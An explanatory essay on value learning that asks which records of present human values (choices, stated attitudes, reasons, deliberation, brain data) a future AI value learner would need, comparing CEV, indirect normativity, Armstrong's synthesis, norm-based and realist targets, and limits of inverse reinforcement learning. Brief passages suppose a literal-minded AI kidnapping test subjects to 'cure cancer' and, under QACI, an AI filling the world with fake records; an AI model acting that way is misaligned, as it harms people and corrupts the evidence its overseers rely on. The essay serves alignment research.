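# Which records of present human values a future value learner would need

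## What does a value learner do, and why might it need records of the past?

In value learning, an AI system works out what people value from evidence about them and then acts on what it has learned. *Value Learning*, a reference page on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, credits Daniel Dewey with proposing the approach in 2011. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains that an instruction such as "cure cancer" leaves out almost everything the person giving it takes for granted, so a very capable system could follow it to the letter by kidnapping test subjects. Nobody can write down all the missing conditions, so the system has to learn them. The term *value learner* covers both such a system and a research effort that uses one. A *record* is any stored evidence of what people value, such as survey answers, interviews, transcripts or logs of choices.

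An assistant that runs the heating for a family might start with two guesses about what matters most to them, low bills or warm rooms, and give each a 50% chance. It assumes that a family who cared most about bills would turn the thermostat down on 80% of cold evenings, and a family who cared most about warmth on 30%. The assistant then sees them turn it down on three cold evenings in a row. That favours low bills by 0.8³ to 0.3³, or about 95% to 5%. Then the grandmother complains that her bedroom is freezing. If a family who cared most about warmth is six times as likely to make that complaint, the probability that this family cares most about bills drops to about 76%, and the assistant might sensibly keep the living room cool and heat her bedroom.

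*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent that assigns probabilities to possible worlds and, for each world, to the sets of values that might be correct. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value across all of these. It also has a reason to keep learning, because better information about the values improves its choices.

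Chatbot training today is a rough version of this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they favour, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the stored comparisons without the reinforcement learning step. Sometimes an AI does the comparing. *Constitutional AI Alignment* quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying that Claude ranks possible responses in light of a written constitution and that the rankings can help train later models.

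### Preferences, values, norms and moral beliefs

Researchers on value alignment are often vague about what the system should learn. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read and annotated 94 papers on the subject, chosen largely by citation count. Most of the papers do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The difference between values and preferences matters for record-keeping, because a record of one may contain nothing about the other.

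A *preference* is a ranking of options. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) takes a formal version from economics, in which a person faced with A and B prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent. The theory doesn't address the person's reasons. Preferences are *stated* when people say what they want and *revealed* when an observer infers them from choices.

A *value* is something that a person treats as good or important and that gives them a reason for many separate preferences. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, similarly describes values as what drives the decisions of individuals and groups. Philosophers also use the word for facts about what is good or bad, which people could get wrong; *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) starts from that sense. A survey can document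 values only in the first sense, as what people hold to be good.

A *moral belief* is a person's view of what is right or wrong. The same 2020 paper suggests that it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs even if nobody can settle whether values are objective. A *norm* is a shared standard for how to act in some role or situation. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to follow norms that suit their social roles and that the people affected agree on, instead of maximising anyone's preferences.

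In the household, choosing 18 degrees over 21 tonight is a preference. Thrift and looking after the grandmother are values. "Nobody touches the thermostat without asking" is a norm, and "wasting fuel is wrong" is a moral belief. The thermostat log contains only the preference, and it would look the same if the family had turned the heating down because the boiler rattled.

Sotala gives a historical example of why the reasons behind a preference matter. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. The invention of the aeroplane raised the question of whether owners could forbid flights. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that in 1946. The decision seems sensible because owners lost little of what they had wanted the rule for, while everyone gained a new way to travel. A learner with a record only of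 people's preference for ownership without an upper limit could not have reached that judgement.

*Value drift* is change over time in what people or a society value, whether or not they would endorse the change. It is a reason to expect that people asked in fifty years will answer differently. *Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values has become so entrenched that later change is very unlikely. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes one possible route to lock-in, in which artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) preserves detailed information about goals for a very long time, perhaps even whole human minds in software, which later generations could consult about new choices. Because lock-in is possible, it matters which evidence a learner has when its conclusions become hard to change.

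### The argument for making records now

The case for recording present values has four premises.

1. A future value learner may need facts about people as they are now: what they prefer, what reasons they give, and where and how they disagree.
2. These people and their circumstances will change.
3. No existing record contains some of these facts, and nobody could infer them from the records that do exist.
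4. People can record at least some of these missing facts now.

If all four premises hold, failing to make the records could leave a future learner without something it needs and can't get any other way. But premises 3 and 4 must be true of the same facts, because nobody can preserve a fact that can't be recorded now, even if it will be impossible to recover later. The argument also doesn't establish that such records are worth making, or that a future learner should obey them.

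Whether premise 1 is true depends on the learning target, meaning what the learner should find out, and so on which records each theory of that target calls for. It also depends on whether a record of behaviour would be enough. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, come closest to writing the premise down as mathematics. They want powerful systems to follow the "will of humanity", which they picture as a table with a row for every person and a column for every item that says something about a possible future. Each cell holds how well that item fits that person's considered wishes. An appendix then asks whether the worth of a future state *x* should depend only on the present table or on earlier ones too. Stripped of its terms for uncertainty and for future generations, their answer is

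$$V(x)=\sum_{T=0}^{t}\alpha^{\,t-T}\,\phi(x,W_T)$$

where *W<sub>T</sub>* is the table at time *T*, *t* is the present, *φ* measures how well the state fits a table, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. At *α* = 0 only the present table counts. With steps of one year, *α* = 0.99 gives the wishes of fifty years ago about 60% of the weight of today's, and *α* = 0.9 gives them about half of one per cent. Konya and colleagues leave the choice of *α* open. But the formula takes the old tables as given, and for any *α* above zero somebody has to have gathered the evidence for them.

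Old records could also matter to someone who sets *α* at zero. That person would give the wishes of the dead no weight but might still use them as evidence, for example about what the living mean by a principle they inherited. Such uses are hard to foresee. *Scaling Science* (2026) describes how researchers used machine-learning tools to search roughly 22,000 old mass spectrometry records (measurements that identify chemicals by mass) for reactions that nobody had noticed, and then confirmed some of them by experiment. It concludes that decisions about what to keep should not rest only on present estimates of usefulness.

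The comparison with chemistry is imperfect. A chemist can often repeat a lost measurement, so losing a record about people is more serious. People also change their minds, so an old record about them is more likely to mislead than an old spectrum. A closer case is PRISM, a dataset of feedback on AI models from 1,500 people in 75 countries. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reanalysed it and found that people who agree on wanting truthfulness have conflicting ideas of what truthfulness is. This finding came from open-ended material as well as numbers, so a file containing only which answer each person picked would have been of little help.

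Premise 2 is the least controversial as stated, since people die and change their minds. It supports the argument only if these changes make something about present values impossible to record later. Change also makes it unclear which version of a person's moral preferences an AI should follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses this question in a study of how people's moral preferences shift over time, and finds that methods relying on choices alone are poor at showing how and why people changed.

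Premise 3 is easier to challenge because it depends on how much a learner could reconstruct from other records, and on what surveys and AI preference datasets already contain. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that people care about much more than they can ever show in their actions, so any learner must predict most of their values from a small sample. He argues that this is possible because human values have a rational structure that lets a learner infer some of them from others. If he is right, a learner could infer many values from a modest archive.

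Another, stranger doubt about premise 3 is that some of the missing facts may not exist. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on sixty years of psychology and survey research to argue that in many domains people have no preference until someone asks for one, and then assemble an answer from the cues and options in front of them. On that view, a question nobody asked has no hidden answer that could be lost. But this also gives a reason to ask people now, because the answers they would assemble from the cues and options of 2026 will exist only if somebody asks.

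The difficulty with premise 4 is scale. Konya and colleagues consider a generous case in which every person on Earth contributes one item to the table and then spends a year doing nothing but judging other people's items, at ten seconds each. They would fill in 0.04% of the table. So it is possible to record a small fraction of these judgments, but somebody has to choose which ones. How much premise 4 is worth in practice will depend on what records of deliberation and moral disagreement can add, and on what it takes to keep any record readable.

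### Safe, at risk, or never made

A record that was lost is as unavailable to a future learner as one that was never made. The difference matters a lot to people acting now, because the two problems have different remedies.

Some records exist and are reasonably safe. The General Social Survey has tracked American opinion on subjects from abortion to marijuana since 1972, and researchers use it constantly. *Value forecasting*, for instance, uses its answers to test whether language models given the data up to some year can predict what Americans said afterwards. For records like these, the remaining work is mostly to keep the question wordings and sampling details with the answers.

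Other records exist and may be lost. Konya and colleagues mention that Remesh, a company that runs large online dialogues, took part in United Nations peacemaking efforts in Libya. Libyans wrote their responses at a particular stage of a conflict, so no one could collect them again. Their survival depends on whoever holds the files, and a company can close, change its software or delete old data for good privacy reasons.

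Some records were never made. Statutes and court rulings preserve the old rule about the air above a landowner's fields, but we mostly can't recover what ordinary landowners thought the rule was for before anyone had seen an aeroplane. Sample surveys of public opinion became common only in the 1930s. Better storage would not have helped, because someone needed to ask the landowners while they were alive and before they had a reason to find the question interesting.

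No established field seems to treat this question as a distinct subject. Konya and colleagues touch on it in a footnote, where they ask whether people should be removed from the table of wishes when they die. They leave the question open and, for now, count only the living. An answer has to draw on several literatures that seldom cite one another. Research on value learning describes what a system would do with the evidence. *What are human values, and how do we align to them?* (2024) divides the task into eliciting values from people, reconciling them, and training a model on the result. Record-keeping belongs to the first step. Survey research has the longest experience with asking people questions, deliberative democracy with getting them to reason together, and archiving with making files last. Whether past people's wishes should count at all is a question for philosophy.

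### Asking the people alive at the time

Instead of consulting an archive, the learner could ask whoever is alive when it needs to know. Those people will live with its decisions, they know their own circumstances, and, unlike an archive, they can answer follow-up questions. Similarly, in Soares's account, a safe learner should notice when its training data leave some aspect of an outcome unsettled and ask its operators about it.

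Old answers may also be worse than none. *Culture in the Code* (2026) objects that historical data record what people expressed under conditions that may no longer exist, which is not the same as what they value. *Preferences for the long-term future [an abandoned research idea]*, a 2019 proposal to survey people in many countries about detailed pictures of the far future, raises similar doubts about such a survey. The future may be so unfamiliar that present preferences have no bearing on it, or those preferences may rest on intuitions that make sense only in present surroundings.

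This view is largely right for a learner that only has to serve the current wishes of living people. The family that moves into the house in thirty years should set its own thermostat, whatever the old log contains. The view is weaker when living people don't know the answer. They can explain why their grandparents held to a rule only if somebody told them or wrote it down. The history of their own values may also affect how a learner should interpret them. McKinlay and colleagues note that autonomous AI systems may shape how human values develop as well as carry them out. If that happens, people will still be able to say what they want, but an investigator will need evidence from before AI's influence to work out how much it influenced their answers.

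## Which records does each theory of what to learn call for?

Theories of value learning disagree about what a learner should learn, so they call for different records. Suppose someone in 2026 can keep only one file on the household with the thermostat. The thermostat log is the right file if a future learner only has to heat the house the way the family liked it, but a recording of the family's arguments about the heating would be far more useful if the learner has to work out what they would have wanted after more thought.

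Much alignment research doesn't define the values it targets. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers, most of which have this gap, and uses a scheme drawn from philosophy, anthropology and sociology to look for the theory of value each paper implies. That theory was often utility maximisation, which treats a person's values as a quantity for the system to increase. Researchers who think this way have a reason to store comparisons between answers, but little reason to store anything else. The review also describes how researchers are replacing human annotators with synthetic data and AI judges, which could close off other ways for people to contest a model's values. If that continues, later training datasets will contain fewer new human judgments.

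### What people prefer now

The most direct target for a value learner is what people prefer at present. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. These machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. The uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask before doing anything drastic and to let people switch it off. It also means that the evidence is never complete, since any new choice a person makes could change the machine's estimate. Russell's broad view of behaviour includes the written record, which he has pointed out is full of people doing things and other people getting upset about them.

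A learner needs some assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, under which people tend to pick the better option but sometimes slip:

$$P(c)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

Here *P(c)* is the probability of choice *c*, 𝔼[*U(c)*] is how good the person expects the result to be, and *β* measures how reliably they pick the better option. At *β* = 0 they choose at random. Someone who sets the thermostat to 18 degrees on 80% of cold evenings and to 21 on the rest is four times as likely to choose 18 as 21, so *β* times the difference in expected utility between the two settings is ln 4, or about 1.4.

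The calculation works only if the record shows that 21 degrees was available. If the boiler couldn't reach 21, the same log would not be evidence of thrift. The record should also show what the person believed, because someone who expected a mild night might turn the heating down without caring about bills.

Researchers have extended the formula from actions to stated comparisons and ordinary speech, so a learner with this target could use interviews as well as logs. But people depart from the formula systematically. For example, they dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and their answers depend on how a question frames the options. A learner can correct for framing only if the record includes the question's exact wording. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the approach treats preferences as fixed and independent of context and company. Where that is false, a comparison with no date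 or setting is hard to use, and even a complete log of choices fits more than one set of values.

### What people would want after reflection

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes a person's decision from their *volition*, which is what they would have chosen if they had known the facts. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is box A and his volition is box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should start by working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would agree they want if they knew more, thought longer and were closer to the people they wish to be.

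The procedure starts with knowledge about each person, which could be a complete readout of the brain or an approximate model of the mind. The AI then changes the model. It corrects false beliefs, gives the person more time and ability to think, moves them towards who they would like to be, and lets them grow up further together with everyone else. It predicts what the altered person would want and estimates how far to trust that prediction. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability *spread* and inconsistency *muddle*, and he uses *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today.

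Next, the AI compares the results across people. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%, and making something specific happen takes more agreement than preventing it. If the results are too chaotic, the AI stops or calls a programmer. If they cohere, humanity's volition can replace the whole procedure with something better. Yudkowsky was still revising all this when he published it, and he treats the rules for weighing agreement as provisional extras.

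Data about people enter the procedure at the start, as models of individual minds. When a reader asked Yudkowsky whether the procedure would treat current and historical people as a dataset and extend the trends, he answered that he had in mind a detailed model of each person. So a century of polls showing growing tolerance would not be the input, although it could help someone build or check the models. Yudkowsky doesn't require the models to be perfect. He imagines an approximate result, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. A learner might reach a result like that with good evidence about populations and patchy evidence about individuals.

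Another of Yudkowsky's examples better shows what a model of a mind has to contain. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people. The AI examines the history of Fred's mind and finds that Fred simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. A learner without access to Fred's brain would need to know the reason he gave, his principle about hatred, his hopes for himself, and how the quarrel began. Fred's answer to a survey question about whether someone should stop Steve would mislead the learner.

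Yudkowsky comes close to the argument for records in an exchange about rights. His correspondent worried that an extrapolated majority could override rights that ought to be inalienable. Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI (FAI) would have to ask the person who perceives such a right, because "it isn't recorded anywhere else an FAI can find it". He is also unsure whether most people want to be better than they are, partly because interviews with ordinary people seldom get into history books.

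Whose minds count depends on when the AI runs the procedure. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, includes everyone alive at the time, a simple rule for people to agree on that covers everyone who could object. The dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, are included only if the extrapolated living decide they should be. Even then, Szilard could be included only if enough evidence about him had survived to extrapolate from. The article also describes CEV as far too complicated for the first advanced AI and suggests it for a later one. The longer the wait, the more of the people alive in 2026 will have died, and they will count only if the living choose to include them and have the records to do so.

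Critics doubt that extrapolation has a definite result. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* argues that people's basic norms leave their moral views very open, and that their surroundings and status games decide much of the rest. If so, Fred could end up with different values if he reflected among monks than if he reflected among stockbrokers, and a perfect scan of his brain would not determine which result to use. A learner might at least be able to use records of the company Fred keeps to identify which surroundings had shaped the views he started with.

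### One person, specified exactly

*Indirect normativity* is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a method for finding out what to value, rather than a list of values. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to write down such a method precisely enough for a machine. The construction has four steps.

1. Collect a large amount of data about one reasonably intelligent person, such as brain imaging. Define *H* as the simplest model that reproduces the data.
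2. Define *T*, an ideal computer with unlimited memory and time, and imagine *H* working at its terminal.
3. Let the imagined person think for as long as they like. They can create pleasant surroundings, copies of themselves, or a community of other people to work with. In the end the process outputs a number.
4. Call that number *U*, and build an AI whose goal is to make *U* as large as possible.

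No real computer could run steps 2 and 3. The AI only has to reason about how they would turn out, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number too long to write down. It might infer that almost anyone in *H*'s position would give torture a low score. Christiano does not consider the scheme an adequate solution to controlling AI, but he presents it as the first precise goal he knows of that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

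The data enter in step 1. If the plan works as described, it needs an extraordinarily detailed record of one volunteer and no records of anyone else, because the imagined person can reconstruct other people by simulating worlds like Earth. A single snapshot of the volunteer would be enough. In the discussion under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, where Christiano announced the idea, one reader asked whether the brain model would go out of date as people changed. The reply was that *H* only starts the process and can later study the kinds of minds people become.

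Other comments in the same discussion weaken the case for such a narrow file. One reader argued that no moral person would simulate whole Earths, because some of the simulated people would live in hell. *H* would then have to learn about humanity from an archive supplied along with the brain data. Another reader worried that a volunteer with selfish values might make the AI serve the simulated people at the expense of the living ones. Evidence about many people would at least help in choosing the volunteer.

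Thirty-three yes-or-no answers are enough to single out anyone on Earth if each one halves the remaining candidates, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. But those answers could be useless for predicting how the person would answer another question. *H* has to behave like the person in situations that nobody has observed, and Christiano's method assumes that the simplest model that fits the data will do so.

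A year earlier, Christiano (2011) had explained in *Hazards for formal specifications* how simplicity can mislead. He measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. If the universe follows simple deterministic laws, the best specification of a person's behaviour may be mostly a description of the universe. Such a program would reproduce everything in the file but teach a learner nothing about the person in particular.

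Another objection in the LessWrong discussion is that a record can be sufficient to define *U* but be in a form that a real AI cannot use. Suppose the AI receives only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. An unlimited computer could find the original by trying every possible file, so the definition of *U* would be mathematically the same, but a real AI would learn nothing from the hash. An encrypted archive with a lost key may likewise determine exactly what someone was like and still be unreadable.

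*QACI*, a later formal scheme, requires the AI to locate particular stored data in the world and reason about what would have followed if those data had been different. The AI might pick the wrong data by accident, or some agent, possibly the AI itself, might fill the world with fakes that are easier to find than the original. A scheme like this therefore depends on *provenance*, meaning evidence of who or what produced a record, when, and whether anyone has altered it.

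### Preferences inside a person's head

Stuart Armstrong distrusts long imagined reflection as a definition of what people value, because the process could badly distort the person reflecting. He and Sören Mindermann had also shown that what someone wants cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. His 2019 research agenda starts instead from *partial preferences*, the small comparisons that people make in their mental models of the world. For example, a woman walking beside a canal winces when she imagines dropping her phone in the water. She has compared two situations that differ in one respect and preferred one, without making a choice that an observer could record.

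A person has many partial preferences, and they conflict. Armstrong proposes to collect them, weight them and combine them into one utility function for that person. *Meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, guide the weighting. If someone craves cigarettes but wishes they didn't, the craving should count for less. Many choices in the synthesis could reasonably be made differently, and Armstrong wants an acceptable result more than a uniquely correct one.

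For this target, the most useful records that existing methods can produce are people's answers to short hypothetical questions and their opinions of their own desires. Brain data might help if someone could read imagined situations from them. The questions have to be short because a long one may create the preference it is supposed to detect. Even a short question may do this. When asked about the canal, the woman could picture her new phone or the cracked one in her drawer. An interviewer who notes which phone she pictured makes a much better record than one who notes only that she would mind losing it.

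Armstrong's later work adds a reason to record borderline cases. AXRP's podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers how an AI could sensibly extend a concept when the world differs from its examples. Physicists had to do this with "mass" when they learned about relativity, and an image classifier trained to spot hot dogs has to do it when given a new combination of sausage and bread. Values have to be extended in the same way. A learner trained on a thousand clear cases of consent may still be unable to determine whether a patient consents when an AI model of her signs the form. Records of people's disagreements over hard cases, and of the features they mention, would help it more than another thousand easy cases.

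### Norms agreed for a role

The norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe differ from one AI system to another. A narrow system would follow criteria specific to its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. The people affected have to agree on these norms, so what a value learner must learn is partly public. Professional codes, complaints procedures and court rulings already document what people expect of a nurse or a lawyer, but fewer such records exist for an AI tutor.

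Present training data are poorly suited to learning norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current methods don't distinguish judgments about a particular norm from overall preferences. A rater comparing a medical assistant's two answers to a frightened patient may choose the second because it is kinder, while thinking the first more accurate. If only the choice is recorded, a learner can't tell what the rater thinks the assistant owes the patient. Asking separately about kindness and accuracy would preserve the rater's judgment about each. Some researchers go further and build what they call a moral graph, which records people's values and the situations in which people think one value wiser than another.

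A later learner would need records of the negotiation as well as the resulting norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour approaches based on agreement, including contractualist ones, which look for principles that people with different interests can all accept. The final text of a code doesn't show whether the patients accepted it or took no part in negotiating it. To judge that, the learner would need to know who took part, what they objected to and what they gave up. Later changes to the norm are also informative, particularly when someone explains which bad case prompted them.

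### If moral questions have right answers

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, so on their view a learner that reproduces human opinion perfectly could still be wrong. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, do not assume that human preferences are the right target, and point out that sociopaths and sadists have preferences too. Evolutionary debunking arguments go further and challenge moral intuitions, on the grounds that these developed because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which does not guarantee that they are true.

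A realist can still use a survey as evidence about the question, though not as the answer to it. The strength of that evidence depends on how people came to their opinions. A thousand people who learned a view from the same sermon provide little more support for it than the preacher does. A view that people reached independently, from different starting points, deserves more weight. So a realist learner would want life histories alongside opinions, and above all the arguments for each view, the best replies, and records of when people changed their minds. Records over long periods would help it tell improvement from mere change, which is one reason for interest in projects like ProgressGym, which trains language models on historical texts.

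Yudkowsky's answer to moral realists is that if some moral argument is so compelling that every open-minded person would accept it, people would accept it during extrapolation, and CEV would find it. A realist who agrees needs roughly the same records as CEV does. Moral truth and the result of CEV would differ only if there are moral truths that people would reject however long they thought. A learner couldn't rely on any archive of human opinion to reveal those truths, though the arguments in it might still help a learner that reasons better than we do.

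### Where the theories overlap

Yudkowsky and Christiano name the data that their procedures start from. The other rows of the table are inferences from what a learner would need to find out for each target. "Main" marks a record type that the target depends on, "helps" marks one that would improve the result, and a dash marks one with little direct use.

| Learning target | Choices | Stated attitudes | Reasons | Life histories | Deliberation | Change over time | Bodily or neural data |
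|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | main | main | helps | – | – | helps | – |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | helps | main | main | helps | main | helps | main |
| Indirect normativity (one person) | helps | helps | helps | helps | – | – | main |
| Armstrong's synthesis | helps | main | main | – | – | helps | helps |
| Norms for social roles | helps | main | main | – | main | helps | – |
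| Moral realism | – | helps | main | helps | main | helps | – |

Stated attitudes and reasons are each of some use for all six targets and a main source for four. Choices and evidence of change over time are each useful for five, but choices are a main source only for present preferences. Deliberation is a main source for three targets and matters little for the rest, so its value depends more on which theory a future learner adopts.

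A good enough brain scan could replace most of the other records for CEV and indirect normativity, but no existing scanner can read a living person's brain in nearly the detail described in those proposals. For people who die before such a scanner exists, a learner would have to model their minds from what they said, wrote and did.

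## Why is a record of behaviour not enough?

Behaviour is the easiest evidence of people's values to collect in bulk. Phones log journeys and shops log purchases, without anyone having to be interviewed. A value learner could apply *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) to these logs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and the system learns by trial and error to score well. In IRL, the system starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

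The method can work well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published use, in Google Maps. Researchers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and used the result to improve route quality by 16–24%.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system built to copy behaviour can do its job even if the preferences it infers are wrong. A route planner, for example, can succeed without knowing why people avoid hills. But a system that has to understand what people want must infer their preferences correctly. This is difficult because several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and any model of how people turn wants into actions will be wrong in some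 respects.

### Two explanations of the same walk

The first obstacle exists even for a perfectly rational person. Suppose a woman walks to work through a park every morning, and all she cares about is arriving. A learner could equally well suppose that she gains five points for taking the path into the park and loses them again when she leaves it. The total for the walk is the same, so both reward functions predict the same mornings. The general form is

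$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a)-h(s)$$

where *r(s,a)* is her true reward for action *a* in situation *s*, *p* is the chance that the action leads to situation *s′*, and *γ* is the weight she gives to the next step compared with this one. The function *h* can be any set of bonuses, such as five points for the park and none for anywhere else. Every choice of *h* gives a different reward function that fits her behaviour.

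The two explanations predict different behaviour when her surroundings change. If roadworks divert the path around the park, the false reward function still gives her five points for setting out on it, but she never reaches the place where she would lose them. An assistant that relied on this function might send her on the diversion for no reason. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments is enough to determine their rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. A log that covers the roadworks, with their dates, could therefore be more useful than a much longer log of identical mornings.

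But the proof assumes that the learner already knows how she plans.

### The slice of cake

On Monday, Nadia tells a friend that she wants to stop eating cake. On Tuesday, a colleague brings a cake to the office and she eats a slice. What should an AI do to help her?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. The reward *R* is what she wants, and the planner *p* is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases and lapses. Her policy *π*, meaning what she would do in each situation, is the planner applied to the reward:

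$$\pi=p(R)$$

A learner can observe *π* and has to work out *p* and *R*. At least three pairs of *p* and *R* fit what Nadia did. In each, leaving the cake alone is worth 0.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for eating | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants cake | Picks the option with the highest reward | +1 | Offer her another slice |
| She is weak-willed | Gives in to food within reach | −1 | Keep cake out of sight |
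| She is perverse | Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | Keep cake away, and reverse her other choices too |

Her remark on Monday doesn't settle which explanation is right, because speech is also behaviour. If she wants cake, she may have made the remark to please her friend. If she is weak-willed, she meant it. If she is perverse, she was again acting against her own wishes when she made it.

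The perverse explanation looks harmless for the cake alone, since the helper does much the same as it would for someone weak-willed, but it would be disastrous for the rest of Nadia's life. If she jumped out of the way of a bus, a learner that accepted this explanation would conclude that she had wanted to be hit. The explanation still fits everything she does, because it reverses both what she wants and how she acts on it, and the two reversals cancel out. If −*p* is the planner that does the opposite of *p*, then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

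Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner (the process that turns a person's rewards into actions). Their proof assumes the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, so a longer log would not help. Without some assumption about how rational the person is, whatever the learner does could turn out to be at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done.

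Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any pair that fits Nadia's behaviour has to reproduce it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Some absurd pairs have programs almost that short, including one in which she wants nothing and acts as she does anyway, and another in which she wants to do whatever she does.

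The right pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to describe Nadia's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce differences like that. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, but the perverse pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Reversing the correct planner and reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a learner can't use simplicity to tell whether Nadia wants something or its opposite.

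People do infer what others want from their behaviour every day. Anyone who saw Nadia dodge the bus would conclude that she didn't want to be hit. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by arguing that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A learner can't get these from observing behaviour alone, but developers could build them in, and a few might be enough.

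The right assumptions to build in depend partly on the society being studied. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Someone building an archive in 2026 could therefore record how people interpret one another. If Nadia's friends think she slipped, or think she simply enjoyed herself, their view is evidence about Nadia and about the assumptions they use.

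### Records that could break the tie

The assumption that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want rules out the perverse explanation. The learner still has to decide whether Nadia wants cake or is weak-willed. Several kinds of record would help, but each requires a further assumption.

| Added record | Example | What the learner has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | On Wednesday she wishes she had refused | Wednesday's view counts for more than Tuesday's |
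| Correction | She tells an assistant to stop ordering cake | She objects to the cake, and not to its price |
| Reason | She says she ate it to please the colleague who baked it | She knows why she did it and is being honest |
| Advice to others | She would tell a friend in her position to refuse | She wants for herself what she recommends to others |
| Choice under changed conditions | She starts taking a longer way to her desk to avoid the kitchen | She has no other reason for the detour |

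*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes two people who would both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice takes a route that passes the doughnut shop and gives in when she gets close. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Her detour is perhaps the most persuasive evidence of her preference, because she walks further to act on it. A list of purchases would show Alice's doughnut but not the café she had set out for. A learner could infer much more from a record of the routes, including the ones each woman turned down.

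Regret is harder to interpret because people's preferences can depend on when someone asks. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of a person who wants to buy a gym membership and then exercise, but whose preference changes by the time the exercise is due. An archive would make people look keener on exercise than they are if it contained only what they said on the day they joined, and lazier if it contained only what they did when the exercise was due. A learner could at least see the conflict if the archive contained dated records of both.

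Corrections and praise depend on what the person expected. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) cites studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Someone may therefore praise a clumsy assistant and say nothing to a good one, even though they are more satisfied with the good one.

To infer values from a choice, a learner also needs to know what the person expected. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through several nights and misses the deadline anyway. From her behaviour alone, a learner might conclude that she enjoys working at night. A note of her original estimate would point to the more likely explanation, that she misjudged the time.

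That example comes from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), in which Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. In their experiments, simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness navigated small grids. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network that imitated planning was inaccurate, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. A more accurate network could reduce these errors, but the method would still need the assumptions.

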